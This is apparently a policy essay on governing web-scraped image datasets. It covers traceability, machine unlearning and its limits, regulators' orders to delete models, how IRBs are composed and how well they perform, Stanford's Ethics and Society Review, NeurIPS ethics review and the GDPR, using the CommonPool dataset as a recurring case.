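In the food industry, a company can recall a bad batch because each business in the chain records where its goods came from and where they went. Scheuerman, Weathington and colleagues (2023), in *From Human to Data to Dataset*, apply this idea of traceability to people in image datasets. They examined 125 datasets made from public sources and argue that collection, copying and withdrawal each make it harder for people to find out where their pictures are. In their example, a photographer's wedding pictures end up in several datasets. A guest who finds her picture in one can't tell which other datasets, or which models, also contain it.

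Version records are the easiest part to fix. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) recommends that dataset hosts issue a new version number whenever a file changes and name someone responsible for each dataset. After a withdrawal, the dataset's permanent web address should lead to a report explaining why it was withdrawn and what people may still do with their copies. With such a report, users of MS-Celeb-1M would not have had to guess what Microsoft meant. Luccioni and Corry (2021) also want a timetable and a right of appeal, which would protect curators from a hasty withdrawal based on a mistaken accusation.

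Many datasets are on sites that do none of this. Wu and colleagues found 44 papers whose data were on personal or laboratory websites and 32 that used Google Drive, which generally don't record versions. Conferences could ask authors which version they used and reject new work that uses withdrawn data without a good reason. This would not recover any copies, but it would make them less useful to academics, who need to publish. It would not affect a company that never publishes its methods.

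### Removing data from a trained model

When a curator deletes a picture from a dataset, models already trained on the picture do not change. The surest remedy is to retrain them without it, but nobody will repeat a training run that cost millions of dollars each time one person objects.

*Machine Unlearning* (2021), by Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues, describes a way to retrain with less computation. The developer divides the training data into separate parts, called shards, trains a model on each, and combines the models' answers. To remove an item, the developer retrains only the model trained on the shard that contained it. With 20 shards, one deletion takes about a twentieth of the computation needed to retrain on all the data.

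The saving shrinks quickly as people's requests accumulate. If 60 people ask for deletion and their data are spread across the shards at random, the expected share of shards that need retraining is

1 − (1 − 1/20)^60 ≈ 95 percent

A batch of 168,000 résumés would affect every shard. Models each trained on a twentieth of the data also tend to be less accurate, and developers of large models normally train one model on all the data.

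Most work on unlearning in large models therefore tries to adjust a finished model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2025), Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues tested such methods on language models. With methods designed to protect the model's other abilities, the model kept an average of 21 percent of the knowledge it was supposed to lose. When the researchers rounded the model's parameters to four bits each, as people often do to run a model on cheaper hardware, the figure rose to 83 percent. The unlearning had changed the parameters so little that rounding largely undid it.

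Further training can also restore information that a model has unlearned. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger took models that had unlearned a set of facts and retrained them on some of those facts. The models recovered 88 percent of their original accuracy on the other facts. Nobody could have guessed those from the facts used in retraining, so the unlearning methods had mostly hidden the information rather than removed it.

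Both experiments used language models, so we can't judge from them how well unlearning would work for one face in an image generator. But if a developer tells a board that a model has unlearned someone's data, the board should ask for extraction tests after compression and after further training. These tests matter most for models that anyone can download, because users can compress those models or train them further.

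*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024), by A. Feder Cooper and colleagues, argues that even perfect removal of one item may not achieve what the person wants. A model that has lost every trace of one résumé may still reproduce the address on it because it learned the address from another page.

### Orders to delete a model

American regulators have sometimes ordered companies to delete models. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission settled a case against Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app. The commission alleged that the company had misled users about face recognition and had kept users' photos after they closed their accounts. The settlement required Everalbum to delete those photos, along with the face recognition models and algorithms it had developed with users' photos.

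The case depended on what Everalbum had told its customers. CommonPool's curators made no promises to the people pictured in the dataset, so a regulator would need a different legal basis. An order also binds only the company it names. If that company has already published its model, other people can keep using it, as they kept using MS-Celeb-1M.

Deleting an entire model because of one résumé would be disproportionate, especially if millions of people use the model. A data use agreement could instead require developers to train each new model on the latest version of the dataset, which would leave out any rows the curators had removed. Developers replace their models often, so a person's data might remain in use for a year or two after a request, but the developer would not need a separate training run to remove the data.

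## Who sits on a board and how well boards perform

Duke University's board set sensible conditions for the DukeMTMC dataset, but it investigated only after journalists reported that the researchers had broken them. Whether a dataset board would do better depends on who its members are, what they know, and whether anyone checks their work.

### Five members and one outsider

The Code of Federal Regulations requires an IRB to have at least five members with varied backgrounds. At least one must have mainly scientific concerns, and at least one must have mainly nonscientific concerns. At least one must have no tie to the institution, personally or through close family. The members should also be diverse enough, in race, gender and culture, for people to respect the board's advice.

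One person can be both the nonscientist and the outside member. A university could meet the minimum with four professors and a retired local lawyer, whom the professors could outvote. GAO's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), a report to Congress, notes that a board can vote without its outside member, although a nonscientist must be present.

Members may not help review a project in which they have a conflicting interest, except to give the board information it asks for. Some members break this rule. GAO cites a 2015 study of board members at academic institutions, which found that 20 percent of those with conflicts did not always disclose them, down from 45 percent ten years earlier. A quarter had voted on a study in which they had a conflict.

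The rule does not address conflicts of interest that affect the whole organisation. For example, a university's board reviews studies that its members know bring the university money. Four of the five boards that GAO examined at universities, hospitals and similar institutions voluntarily excluded the officials who raise research funds.

The institution must also keep records, including minutes that show who attended, how many members voted each way, why the board required changes or refused a study, and how it settled any disputes. The rule does not require anyone to publish these records, so one board may never learn how another answered the same question.

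CommonPool was built without prior approval from people outside the project who could refuse it. Even a minimal board would have required that approval. The curators would have had to explain to at least five people why checking 3,293 images was enough to trust a face detector with billions. Some of the benefit of a board comes from researchers preparing for such questions.

### Who could speak for the people in the data

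The regulation calls for members with "sensitivity to such issues as community attitudes", which makes most sense when the subjects live near the board. Nearly two-thirds of the captions in CommonPool are not in English. The retired lawyer can probably guess how her neighbours would feel about the sleep study, but she would know much less about how a family in Vietnam would feel about finding their child's school photograph in CommonPool.

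Boards may also misjudge how people feel about researchers using their public posts. Pennekamp and colleagues cite a survey of Twitter users in which 61 percent did not know that researchers used tweets, and 65 percent thought researchers should not do so without permission. In studies of IRBs, however, respondents felt that public data did not require consent.

No committee could represent everyone in a web-scraped dataset. But a board could recruit a few ordinary people for each large review, chosen by lot from the countries and language groups that supply most of the data, and pay them for their time. The Common Rule lets boards invite outside experts, but those experts cannot vote. A dataset board should give its lay members votes, because otherwise the specialists could ignore them. Lay members might notice things that software engineers miss, such as why a mother would post a picture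 of her sick child on a patient forum but object to its inclusion in a training set.

The board would need one specialist who understands web archives and download programs, and another who knows enough statistics to judge the curators' samples. It would also need a security researcher who could try to identify people in the data, a lawyer who knows the privacy laws of several countries, and help from child protection specialists.

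Many people with these skills work, or hope to work, for companies that build datasets. If a board used them only as advisers, its voting members would depend on advice they could not check. Two voting technical members from different employers could at least challenge each other.

### How much boards disagree

Jessica Vitak and colleagues studied staff at 59 American boards in *Ethics Regulation in Social Computing Research* (2017). They found no consensus on which studies of social media and similar data needed review, according to Pennekamp and colleagues. Evans's report on a federal workshop about privacy in health research says that 93 percent of respondents agreed that online data raised ethical issues. Only 55 percent thought their board was well versed in the technical side of collecting such data, and 57 percent thought it had the expertise to keep up with changes.

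Zimmer and Chapman (2020), in *Ethical Review Boards and Pervasive Data Research*, surveyed 77 American board members about digital data that researchers often collect without people's knowledge. Only 25 percent agreed that their board's members were well versed in the technical aspects. Seventy percent said their institution gave members no training on the ethics of such data, and 54 of the 59 who answered a question about checklists or guidelines said their board had none. Vitak's study asked about different things, so the 25 percent figure does not show that boards had become less competent since then.

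The survey also described eleven hypothetical projects and asked how the respondent's board would probably classify each one. These are the numbers of answers for five of them:

| Project | Not human-subjects research | Exempt | Expedited review | Full board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scrape newspaper comments, with usernames, against the site's terms | 11 | 8 | 8 | 13 |
| Copy newspaper comments by hand, with usernames, within the site's terms | 25 | 10 | 7 | 2 |
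| Study a political event using another researcher's collection of public tweets, with identities removed | 26 | 13 | 6 | 1 |
| Scrape a health forum and combine it with tweets to predict mental illness | 11 | 8 | 7 | 15 |
| Scrape dating-site photographs through a fake profile to predict sexual preference | 3 | 2 | 10 | 31 |

The projects in the first two rows study the same kind of comments. The second is arguably more intrusive because it examines individuals' political views, while the first measures only public sentiment. Yet 13 of 40 respondents expected a full review of the first project, and only 2 of 44 expected one of the second. The site's terms of service probably explain much of the difference, although the Common Rule's definition of a human subject does not mention them. Respondents also cited the terms to support opposite answers about the first project.

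The dating-site project is the closest to a dataset of scraped faces, and two-thirds of the respondents expected the full board to review it, even though the researchers promised not to release the photographs. That is far stricter than the real board's decision on the CommonPool audit. The fake profile and the sensitive purpose may explain the strictness. A curator who collected ordinary portraits from open pages would probably meet less resistance, and researchers who reused an existing collection might meet even less, as the table row on tweets collected by another researcher suggests.

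These were volunteers' predictions. Lee Green and colleagues (2006) recorded real decisions in *Impact of Institutional Review Board Practice Variation on Observational Health Services Research*, when they needed approval for one observational study at 43 Department of Veterans Affairs clinics. One site exempted the study, although the study did not qualify for exemption. Ten gave it expedited review, 31 sent it to the full board, and one rejected it as too risky. The research staff spent about 4,680 hours on the approvals.

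Some disagreement between boards is reasonable because careful people can weigh the same risk differently. Disagreement is harder to defend when boards apply the same federal definitions to the same plan and cannot agree whether it needs review. If a few dozen boards reviewed web datasets, curators with partners at several universities could submit their project to the most lenient one.

### Nobody has measured how well boards protect people

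There is no accepted way to tell whether a board is good, and a strict board isn't necessarily a good one. GAO found that the two federal bodies responsible for IRBs, the Office for Human Research Protections and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), had never assessed how effectively boards protect people. Government inspectors had recommended developing ways to measure this as early as 1998.

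The agencies inspect boards to see whether they follow the rules. The Office oversaw more than 2,100 boards and completed 88 inspections between 2010 and 2021, or about seven a year, with none in 2021. The FDA averaged 133 a year and found violations serious enough for official action in 4 percent of its inspections.

Both agencies choose which boards to inspect partly by how many studies each board reviews, but the boards' figures are unreliable. One organisation with eight boards added up all their studies and reported the total for each board, so it appeared to review eight times as many as it did. The Office told GAO that it did not verify these numbers.

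About 200 American organisations are accredited by the only active accreditor, but some of GAO's experts said the process focuses on policies and paperwork and does not examine a board's decisions. Only one of the eleven boards GAO studied surveyed research participants about their experience. A dataset board could not easily do this because it would not know who the participants were.

HHS asked experts how to measure board effectiveness, and SACHRP gave its advice in October 2023. HHS adopted no new measure, but GAO closed its recommendation on the subject as implemented because the agencies had held these discussions.

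### The case against boards

The historian Zachary Schrag argued in *Ethical Imperialism* (2010) that federal officials designed the rules for medicine and then extended them to the social sciences, with little evidence that interviews and surveys harmed anyone and little advice from the people who conducted them. Historians then had to explain to medical researchers why they could not list every question in advance, or why an interviewee might want to be named. *Digital ethnography* makes a similar complaint about the review of online research, and attributes the problem to excessive standardisation and a process still modelled on biomedicine.

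The law professor Carl Schneider went further in *The Censor's Hand* (2015), arguing that the system does more harm than good. In his view, research seldom injures people, and the law, employers and professional discipline already deter most misconduct. He argued that boards delay useful studies, and that when a study would have led to a better treatment, patients die during the delay. He also objected that boards work from vague principles and need not follow their own earlier decisions, and that their decisions can't be appealed to another body. He compared board review of interviews and surveys to censorship because it requires researchers to get permission to ask people questions.

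Critics often cite a project in Michigan that reduced bloodstream infections in intensive care by having doctors follow a short checklist of precautions they were already supposed to take, such as washing their hands. A Johns Hopkins board had treated the project as exempt. In 2007 the Office for Human Research Protections decided that the exemption was wrong, and the hospitals stopped collecting data until the Office relented early the next year.

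Ordinary reviews can also take months. Two of the university or hospital boards in GAO's sample took about 18 weeks to give final approval, while two independent boards, which belong to no research institution, took about three. GAO's interviewees explained that university board members are mostly unpaid volunteers with other jobs, and that their boards meet less often. University boards also sometimes try to improve a study's design when they only need to decide whether it is acceptable.

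Defenders reply that researchers used to judge their own work, and that Tuskegee was one result. *Outrage of the Month* (Steinbrook, 2025) cites the more recent death of Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old who joined a gene-transfer trial at the University of Pennsylvania in 1999. The trial did not adequately protect its participants, and the reaction to his death led to the creation of the Office for Human Research Protections. The case is a good argument for oversight but a weaker one for boards, because a board had approved the trial.

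Defenders can also say that research injures few people partly because boards make researchers change dangerous plans. Nobody can count the injuries that would otherwise have happened, and without a measure of boards' effectiveness, neither Schneider nor his opponents can prove their case. Independent boards are faster, which suggests that more money and staff would remove much of the delay. The 2017 revision addressed some of Schrag's complaints by excluding oral history and journalism about particular people from the rule's definition of research.

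Schneider's argument about lost lives applies more to a dataset of cancer scans than to CommonPool. CommonPool's curators took over three months just to download the pictures, so an 18-week review would have been irritating but not disastrous. His argument about censorship is stronger. A dataset is a publication, and a board with vague powers might block one because it embarrassed a powerful company or because the board's members disliked the subject. A dataset board should therefore have a deadline, a short list of grounds for refusal, a duty to publish its reasons, and an appeal panel. Of these, the Common Rule requires only written reasons for refusing human-subjects research, and they go only to the researcher and the institution.

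*Social Data* takes a middle position, suggesting that an approval process designed for social data could suit such research better than one designed for clinical trials. It describes the typical harms as breaches of privacy or exposure to disturbing images, rather than the severe and irreversible effects a drug can have. That description fits most rows in a web dataset, but exposing some people's home addresses could cause severe and irreversible harm.

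### Boards that charge for review

Dataset curators who wanted a quick decision could already pay an independent board for one. GAO reports that independent boards reviewed 25 percent of research on certain investigational drugs in 2012 and 48 percent in 2021. Two companies backed by private equity, WCG and Advarra, handled about 92 percent of the independent boards' share in 2021, or around 44 percent of all such research.

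These boards have advantages. They often meet at least once a week, pay their members, and can recruit from a larger pool. One expert told GAO that the boards had earned a high level of trust because their staff were well trained. They could probably assemble a panel of dataset specialists sooner than most universities.

But independent boards review the studies of their own customers, who can take their business elsewhere. Most of GAO's experts worried that pressure for profit or speed might make boards owned by private equity less attentive to harm. The Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2023) presented GAO's report as evidence that private equity had worsened conflicts of interest and gaps in oversight. GAO was more cautious, reporting benefits as well as concerns, and it did not show that independent boards protected people less well than other boards.

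In 2009, GAO tested the system by inventing a medical device and submitting a plan to test it on people. One of the three independent boards it contacted approved the plan, and that board later closed. The test shows that a board can approve a study without discovering that the product does not exist. However, one approval is not enough to estimate a failure rate, and GAO did not test university boards this way.

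To reduce conflicts of interest, several of the independent boards in GAO's sample bar salespeople from membership and meetings, and some forbid members to own shares in the company. A regulator could do more by assigning each dataset to a board and collecting the fee itself, so that the curator could not choose the most agreeable board. It could also require curators to disclose any earlier refusal, which the Common Rule does not require.

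### Companies that review themselves

Under the Common Rule, a private company can also set up its own board, so Google could in principle have reviewed JFT-300M with a board of four employees and one outsider. The employees would have been judging a project their employer wanted, knowing that the company could replace them.

No law requires board review for most company research. Scientific journals typically require approval for research with people, as *Exploring Ethics* notes, but that affects only companies that publish.

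In 2012 Facebook altered the news feeds of nearly 700,000 people, without asking for their explicit consent, to see whether more positive or negative posts would change their own language. Researchers at Cornell University helped analyse the results, but Cornell's board decided that it had no authority over the project because Facebook had run the experiment for its own purposes. The rule did not cover Facebook, and Cornell was not responsible for the part of the project that affected people. A university that trained a model on a dataset scraped by a company could avoid review by dividing the work in the same way.

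After the criticism, Facebook created an internal review process. A similar process would be a useful first stage for datasets, because it can catch problems early and employees know the company's systems far better than outsiders do. For the final decision, most of the voting members should come from outside the company, serve fixed terms, and be free to publish a refusal, since outsiders otherwise can't tell whether the board has ever refused anything.

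### Federal oversight after the cuts

The government has become less able to supervise boards of any kind. HHS terminated SACHRP, the committee that produced much of the federal advice on AI research, on 31 March 2025. Former members have formed a private successor, which can publish advice but has no official role.

HHS disbanded 77 advisory committees that year, including SACHRP, more than a quarter of its total, according to a *Nature* analysis reprinted in Scientific American's *Key U.S. science panels are being axed* (2026). The closures followed an executive order meant to reduce waste, and a White House spokesman called the panels redundant. Some scientists accepted that certain committees no longer served a purpose. But SACHRP had advised on AI less than three years before it closed, and the questions it raised were still open.

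Steinbrook reported that the Office for Human Research Protections was down to about ten staff by the spring of 2025. Its full level is about 40, but it had not been near that for some time. GAO had earlier counted about 21 staff, three or four of whom worked on compliance, so the cut to ten removed roughly half the staff.

Plans to improve the evidence also stopped. Molly Klote, the director dismissed in July 2025, told Defino that the Department of Veterans Affairs had agreed to pay for a coordinator for five years to test parts of the Common Rule that rested mainly on expert opinion. She did not know what had happened to the agreement. The National Institutes of Health had also offered money for routine audits of research it funds, but the plan lapsed after the official who made the offer retired.

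In December 2025 the Office told GAO that it was developing a new way to choose boards for inspection, but that staff cuts were slowing the work. The FDA had calculated that inspecting every board once in five years would take more than 300 inspections a year, about three times its current number. It decided to give priority to independent boards, which review about half the clinical research it regulates but had made up less than 5 percent of the boards it selected for inspection. It now plans to inspect each independent board at least every five years. The FDA's inspections would not cover a board that reviewed only web datasets, because the agency regulates medical products.

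### How university boards handle AI protocols

Universities and research groups have had to work out much of their own approach to AI. The MRCT Center's *Framework for Review of Clinical Research Involving AI* (2025) gives boards a series of questions. The center, based at Harvard and Brigham and Women's Hospital, developed it with WCG, and the task force included staff from Microsoft, Google DeepMind, and universities. The first questions are whether a project is research and whether it involves human participants. Later questions cover what the AI is for, what is known about it, what risks it poses, and whether the project is exempt.

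For an AI system still in early development, reviewers should ask where the data came from, on what terms people originally provided it, and whether combining datasets could identify someone. CommonPool's curators would have had trouble answering any of these questions, but they would probably never have been asked them, because the framework generally requires no review if a project has no human participants as federal rules define them. The framework was written for clinical research, mostly for studies that use AI on patients.

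*IRB Review of AI in Medical Research* (Huang, 2026) describes a form and a screening stage that Emory University has added to its ordinary review. Chuan Huang, a radiology researcher who has reviewed for Emory's board since 2016, was giving his own view rather than official policy. The form separates conventional machine learning from more advanced systems. If a study raises a serious problem specific to AI, a human expert advises the board, which makes the decision.

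Huang does not think every AI study needs an expert reviewer. If a fixed model outlines tumours on old brain scans and nobody uses the results to treat the patients, ordinary review is enough. A board is more likely to need an expert if a chatbot gives patients unscripted advice, or if researchers plan to distribute a model that was trained on identifiable information and might disclose it.

That last case is close to what happens with web datasets. In one of Huang's examples, researchers train a language model on identifiable clinical notes to predict Alzheimer's disease, and a patient later asks them to remove her notes. He advises researchers to explain in the consent form what they can remove after training, and to promise retraining only if they could do it. This is sound advice, and a dataset board could ask curators to be equally honest. But the advice applies only to studies that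 a board reviews, and it depends on a consent form, which Emory's patients receive and people in web datasets generally do not.

### One board or many

The Common Rule's single-IRB requirement for joint federal projects is meant to avoid the repetition that Green's team went through at 43 clinics. Klote told Defino the idea was good in theory but "incredibly difficult" in practice. Her former department had to grant several waivers, partly because some universities' computer systems did not meet federal security rules. She also said nobody had collected data on whether the requirement worked.

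A drawback of central review in medicine is that a distant board knows less about the place where the research happens. GAO found four university or hospital boards that also acted as the single board for other institutions. All four arranged routine visits to studies at their own institutions, but none did so for studies elsewhere. Local boards can also find out from their own patients and staff that something has gone wrong.

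The usual reasons for keeping review local are weak for web datasets, and the need for rare technical skills is a strong reason to centralise it. There is no ward or laboratory to visit, and any board with enough storage can inspect a release by downloading it, as the auditors of CommonPool did. A local board also has little local knowledge to contribute, because the people in the data do not live near the curators. Half the board members who answered Zimmer and Chapman's question about workload saw ten or fewer projects a year involving this kind of digital data. Most boards would see very few datasets of CommonPool's size and could not justify hiring a statistician and a security researcher for them.

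A central board would also learn from its own cases. If it published its decisions, a curator could check in advance how it treats résumé sites or blurred faces. It should leave small, low-risk projects to universities to avoid becoming the bottleneck that critics expect.

The main danger of a single central board is that its mistakes would affect everyone, or that one company or government could control it. Scientific American reports that in April 2026 the Trump administration dismissed all 22 members of the board that oversees the National Science Foundation. The White House said that a 2021 Supreme Court ruling had raised constitutional questions about the board's membership. A central dataset board inside the federal government could lose its members just as quickly. It would be safer outside any single agency, with money from several sources and members appointed by different bodies.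 It would also need legal authority over companies, which a private organisation could not give itself.

One specialist board would probably review the largest datasets better than hundreds of local ones, but the evidence is too thin to assume this. GAO has suggested testing boards with mock protocols, and researchers could run a similar test before Congress gave a dataset board any power. They could hide fake passports, badly blurred faces and invented medical records in a small artificial dataset, submit it to a specialist panel and twenty university boards, and compare how many problems each found, how long each took, and what each told the curators to do.

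## Other forms of review that could examine datasets

No country has a dedicated board for training datasets, but several organisations already review data or AI research in ways that an IRB does not. Each would catch some problems that an IRB misses, although none was set up to review web scrapes like CommonPool.

### Review before the money arrives

In 2020 a group at Stanford University set up the Ethics and Society Review (ESR) to examine the risks to society that the Common Rule's long-range effects clause keeps out of IRB review. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021) explain in *ESR* that most AI research at Stanford never went before the IRB, but that researchers often needed money. The group therefore persuaded the university's main AI institute to withhold grants until applicants had completed the review.

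An applicant submits a statement of at least a page along with the grant proposal. The statement must describe the risks to society as a whole, to groups within it and to the rest of the world. It must then set out principles that anyone in the field should follow to reduce those risks, and show how the project's design applies them. Bernstein and colleagues added this second part because early applicants tended to name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely. Under the instructions, applicants also address what would happen if a company outside their control copied the work. CommonPool's curators would have had a lot to cover in response, because they released their dataset for others to build on.

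The institute first chooses the proposals it wants to fund. At least two professors, one from a related field and one with a different perspective, then read each proposal and rate their concern from 1 to 5. The full panel, which has included philosophers, historians, doctors and computer scientists, discusses the proposals that caused the most concern. It can recommend funding, ask the researchers to respond or, as a last resort, recommend against funding. The institute makes the final decision.

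In its first year the ESR reviewed six large grants and 35 small ones. It asked for a response from all six large projects and ten of the small ones, and eventually supported all 41. One team planned an AI tutor that would learn to keep students enrolled. The panel pointed out that the software might concentrate on students who were easy to keep and neglect those most likely to drop out, and the team promised to work with experts in educational equity. Another team planned a system to detect stress at work, which an oppressive employer could use to spy on staff. The panel accepted a promise to explain the system's privacy protections, and their importance, in every paper about it, though an employer could easily ignore those papers.

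Bernstein and colleagues surveyed the lead researchers on the 35 small grants and heard from 23. Of these, 58 percent said the review had influenced their project's design, and all were willing to go through it again. If the review influenced none of the 12 projects that did not reply, the share would be about 38 percent. The survey had no comparison group, so it could not establish what the researchers would have done without the review. A few had applied to the programme because it included the review. The survey also measured researchers' opinions, not whether the finished projects did less harm.

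By November 2024 the ESR had reviewed more than 160 proposals, worth over $67 million, according to Stanford HAI (2024), a letter from the people who run it. Applicants and the panel raised bias as a risk in 80 percent of the institute's projects, deliberate misuse in 61 percent and loss of privacy in 45 percent. The letter's best evidence that the review can change a project is a single case. A team building software to predict whether new chemicals are toxic realised, from an example in the ESR's instructions, that someone could use it to design poisons. The panel pressed for stronger precautions. The researchers consulted policymakers, companies and other scientists, found the existing guidance inadequate and returned to the ESR for more advice, which led it to develop a framework for preventing misuse of AI in biomedicine.

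For a dataset, this kind of review would fill the gap on group harm while the curators could still change their plans. A panel could have asked CommonPool's curators which groups their filter would remove, or why they needed clear faces. Rahimzadeh and colleagues recommend a similar assessment for clinical trials that use AI. But a panel can't know how many passports a dataset will contain before anyone has collected the data, so somebody would still have to check the collected data before release.

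A company that pays for its own dataset doesn't apply for a grant, but Bernstein and colleagues suggest that companies could attach a review to another resource, such as permission to hire staff. For a large dataset, computing time might work better, since processing billions of images requires it. The company would still be reviewing itself, though. Phoebe Friesen, a bioethicist at McGill University, says in Relias Media's *IRBs Are Reviewing Artificial Intelligence Research, Outside Expertise Needed* that many boards in the technology industry are "advisory, internal, and hidden from public view".

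Government grants are a more direct way to reach academic curators. Stanford HAI urged the National Science Foundation to ask applicants about possible harms to society, since they already have to describe the benefits. The foundation helped fund CommonPool, so its curators would have faced such a question.

### Review when the paper is finished

Conferences can reach companies that funders can't, because many company researchers want to publish. The NeurIPS code of ethics also sets a higher standard for curators than the Common Rule does. Its data rules cover both public and private datasets. Under the code, anyone who creates a dataset from real people's data should ask for explicit consent "or explain why they were unable to do so". Authors should expose as little identifying information as possible, and should not use withdrawn datasets except to audit or criticise them.

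The NeurIPS code of ethics has no exemption for public data, but a curator can satisfy its rule on consent by explaining why consent was not obtained. NeurIPS accepted the LAION-5B paper in 2022, before the final code was published, and gave it an award. It accepted the CommonPool paper in 2023.

Ethics review at NeurIPS normally starts when an ordinary reviewer flags a paper. Ethics reviewers then comment on the risks and recommend changes, but only the main reviewers and chairs decide which papers to accept (NeurIPS, 2026). They may reject a paper for grossly violating the conference's code of ethics, though they have rarely done so. Each ethics reviewer reads up to five papers, mostly during two weeks in July.

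Reviewers have shown little agreement on which papers to flag. *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021) reports that reviewers flagged 265 of 9,122 submissions. Two separate committees reviewed the same 882 papers. At least one committee flagged 42 of these, but both flagged only three. The organisers also had to search the submissions for papers that used withdrawn datasets, because reviewers had missed some of them. They rejected one paper from the main programme on ethical grounds and accepted eight on condition that their authors made changes, which they all did.

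Dataset papers raise more concerns than other papers. Luccioni, Raji and colleagues (2022), in *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process*, counted 81 flagged papers in the conference's datasets programme, of which 31 had confirmed problems. In four cases the problems were severe enough for the ethics chairs to recommend rejection or conditional acceptance. The chairs did not require any authors to use an IRB, because access to IRBs varies so much between countries.

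A year later, NeurIPS (2023) gave a higher figure for 2022, 112 flagged papers out of 447, or 25 percent. In 2023 the rate fell to 11 percent. The organisers interpreted the drop as a sign that researchers were taking ethics more seriously. That may be true, but the reviewers may also have changed what they flagged.

In 2026, *STRABLE* answered that the NeurIPS checklist's question on IRB approval did not apply to its public tables. It gave the same answer to the question about safeguards for releasing risky material, explaining that none of its content posed a high risk of misuse. That question lists scraped datasets as an example, and some of *STRABLE*'s tables came from scraped web pages. The explanation is plausible for tables about food, commerce and infrastructure, but the authors judged the risk themselves.

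Authors can also answer "yes" without going to an IRB. The code tells researchers who deal directly with people to follow their institution's procedure, but if none exists, they may use "an equivalent informal process", such as a review by colleagues. *HABIT* (Song, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) relied on this provision for a dataset of 164 hours of people working alongside a robot. The project's principal investigator, a senior manager from outside the data-collection team, and a data-security reviewer carried out the review. They signed a record covering six kinds of risk, including injury, pressure to take part and exposure of identifiable data.

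The three reviewers did useful work. The people filmed, about ten employees of the researchers' institution, gave written consent. They were guaranteed that refusing would not affect their jobs, and they could take complaints to a reviewer outside their chain of command. The researchers blurred faces in the public version, although the consent form did not require it, and found that blurring made almost no difference to a robot's performance. They warned participants that they could remove a person's recordings from their own copies within 14 working days but could not recall copies others had downloaded.

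An IRB would still have been more independent, because it would have included an outside member and the principal investigator could not have voted. HABIT's review concerned about ten people whom the researchers could talk to. If curators of a web scrape used the same arrangement, the three people involved probably wouldn't know anyone in the data. NeurIPS could at least ask authors to name the type of review they used, say who sat on it and explain why no formal board was available.

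*Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026) examined whether ethics flags change research at ICLR, another leading machine learning conference. The study found 446 papers that reviewers had flagged, that were rejected or withdrawn, and that later appeared elsewhere. In 217 cases the authors had done nothing visible about the concern, and in another 153 they had mainly changed how they described it. Only 76 cases, or 17 percent, involved a change in methods or procedures, such as removing identifying details or getting IRB review.

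The study leaves out accepted papers and projects that researchers abandoned, so flags may have more effect than it suggests. Even so, a weak response is likely because curators have already collected the data, and often released them, by the time a reviewer sees the paper. CommonPool had been online for months before the conference met. Nishi and colleagues propose an ethics review before the research is finished and a rule requiring authors to tell the next conference about earlier flags. A conference that adopted both could influence how curators collect data, but refusing to publish a paper would still not remove the dataset from the web.

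### What European law asks of a curator

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to both companies and universities, and it covers personal data even when the data is publicly available online. A curator therefore needs a legal basis for scraping photographs of identifiable people. One possible basis is consent. Another is legitimate interest, which requires that the curator have a lawful and clearly defined interest, need the data to pursue it, and show that the interests and rights of the people in the photographs do not outweigh it.

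If the work is likely to put people at high risk, the curator must also write a data protection impact assessment before starting. The assessment describes what the curator will do and why, whether the work is necessary and proportionate, the risks to the people concerned, and how the curator will reduce those risks. Where appropriate, the curator should ask those people or their representatives for their views.

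The curator writes both assessments and decides whether they are good enough. Nobody outside the organisation has to approve them unless a high risk remains after safeguards, in which case the curator must consult the data protection regulator. The regulator normally has eight weeks to give written advice and can prohibit the work. Curators who overestimate their safeguards never reach this stage. If CommonPool's curators had believed that their face detector worked well, they might have concluded that little risk remained. The regulation also doesn't require curators to publish the assessment, so outsiders might never have been able to correct the mistake.

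The regulator can still investigate later, and it has much more power than an IRB. It can fine a company, stop it from using data and order it to delete the data.

In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, issued Opinion 28/2024 on how these rules apply to AI models. Two of the four questions the board received were about legitimate interest, one in developing a model and one in using it (EDPB, 2024). The other two were whether a trained model counts as anonymous and what happens if a developer trained it unlawfully.

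The Board accepted that legitimate interest can justify training if developers carry out the three-step test, as A&O Shearman's *EDPB publishes opinion on personal data processing relating to AI model development* explains. Developers can strengthen their case in the balancing step by protecting people better. Slaughter and May's *AI development meets GDPR* mentions an unconditional right to opt out from the outset and, for scraping, limits on what the scraper collects. A curator might exclude patient forums and résumé sites. The second step would also raise an awkward question about necessity for CommonPool's curators, because their own experiments showed that blurring faces made little difference to accuracy.

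The Board rejected the idea that a model trained on personal data is always anonymous and told regulators to decide case by case. If a developer trains a model unlawfully but makes it truly anonymous before anyone uses it, the earlier breach should not affect the model's later operation, a point repeated in a presentation by the EDPB (2025). People whose data the developer misused would then have no claim against the model itself, so a regulator should want strong extraction tests before accepting that a model is anonymous. The presentation also listed guidelines on web scraping among the Board's coming work.

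In 2024, Meta postponed its plan to train AI on European users' public Facebook and Instagram posts after the Irish regulator raised concerns. It announced a revised plan the next year, and a German consumer organisation asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne to stop it. The court refused in May 2025, finding in a summary judgment that Meta could rely on legitimate interest. The posts were already public, Meta had told users about the plan, and they could object or make their posts private.

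The delay shows that a regulator can make a large company wait and change its plans before training, which an IRB has no power to do for privately funded work. The judgment shows that European law does not necessarily require consent, but the reasons that helped Meta would help a web scraper much less. Meta could notify its users in the app, while CommonPool's curators had no way to contact the people in their pictures. Even Meta's notice would not have reached someone without an account who appeared in a friend's photograph.

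The EU is considering whether to write this use of legitimate interest into the GDPR through a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. According to Loyens & Loeff's *The Digital Omnibus*, the European Commission proposed an article confirming that organisations may rely on legitimate interest to train, test and validate AI systems. The Commission also proposed that information should not count as personal data for an organisation that has no reasonable means of identifying the person. This would have brought European law closer to the Common Rule, under which identifiability depends only on what "the investigator" can readily find out.

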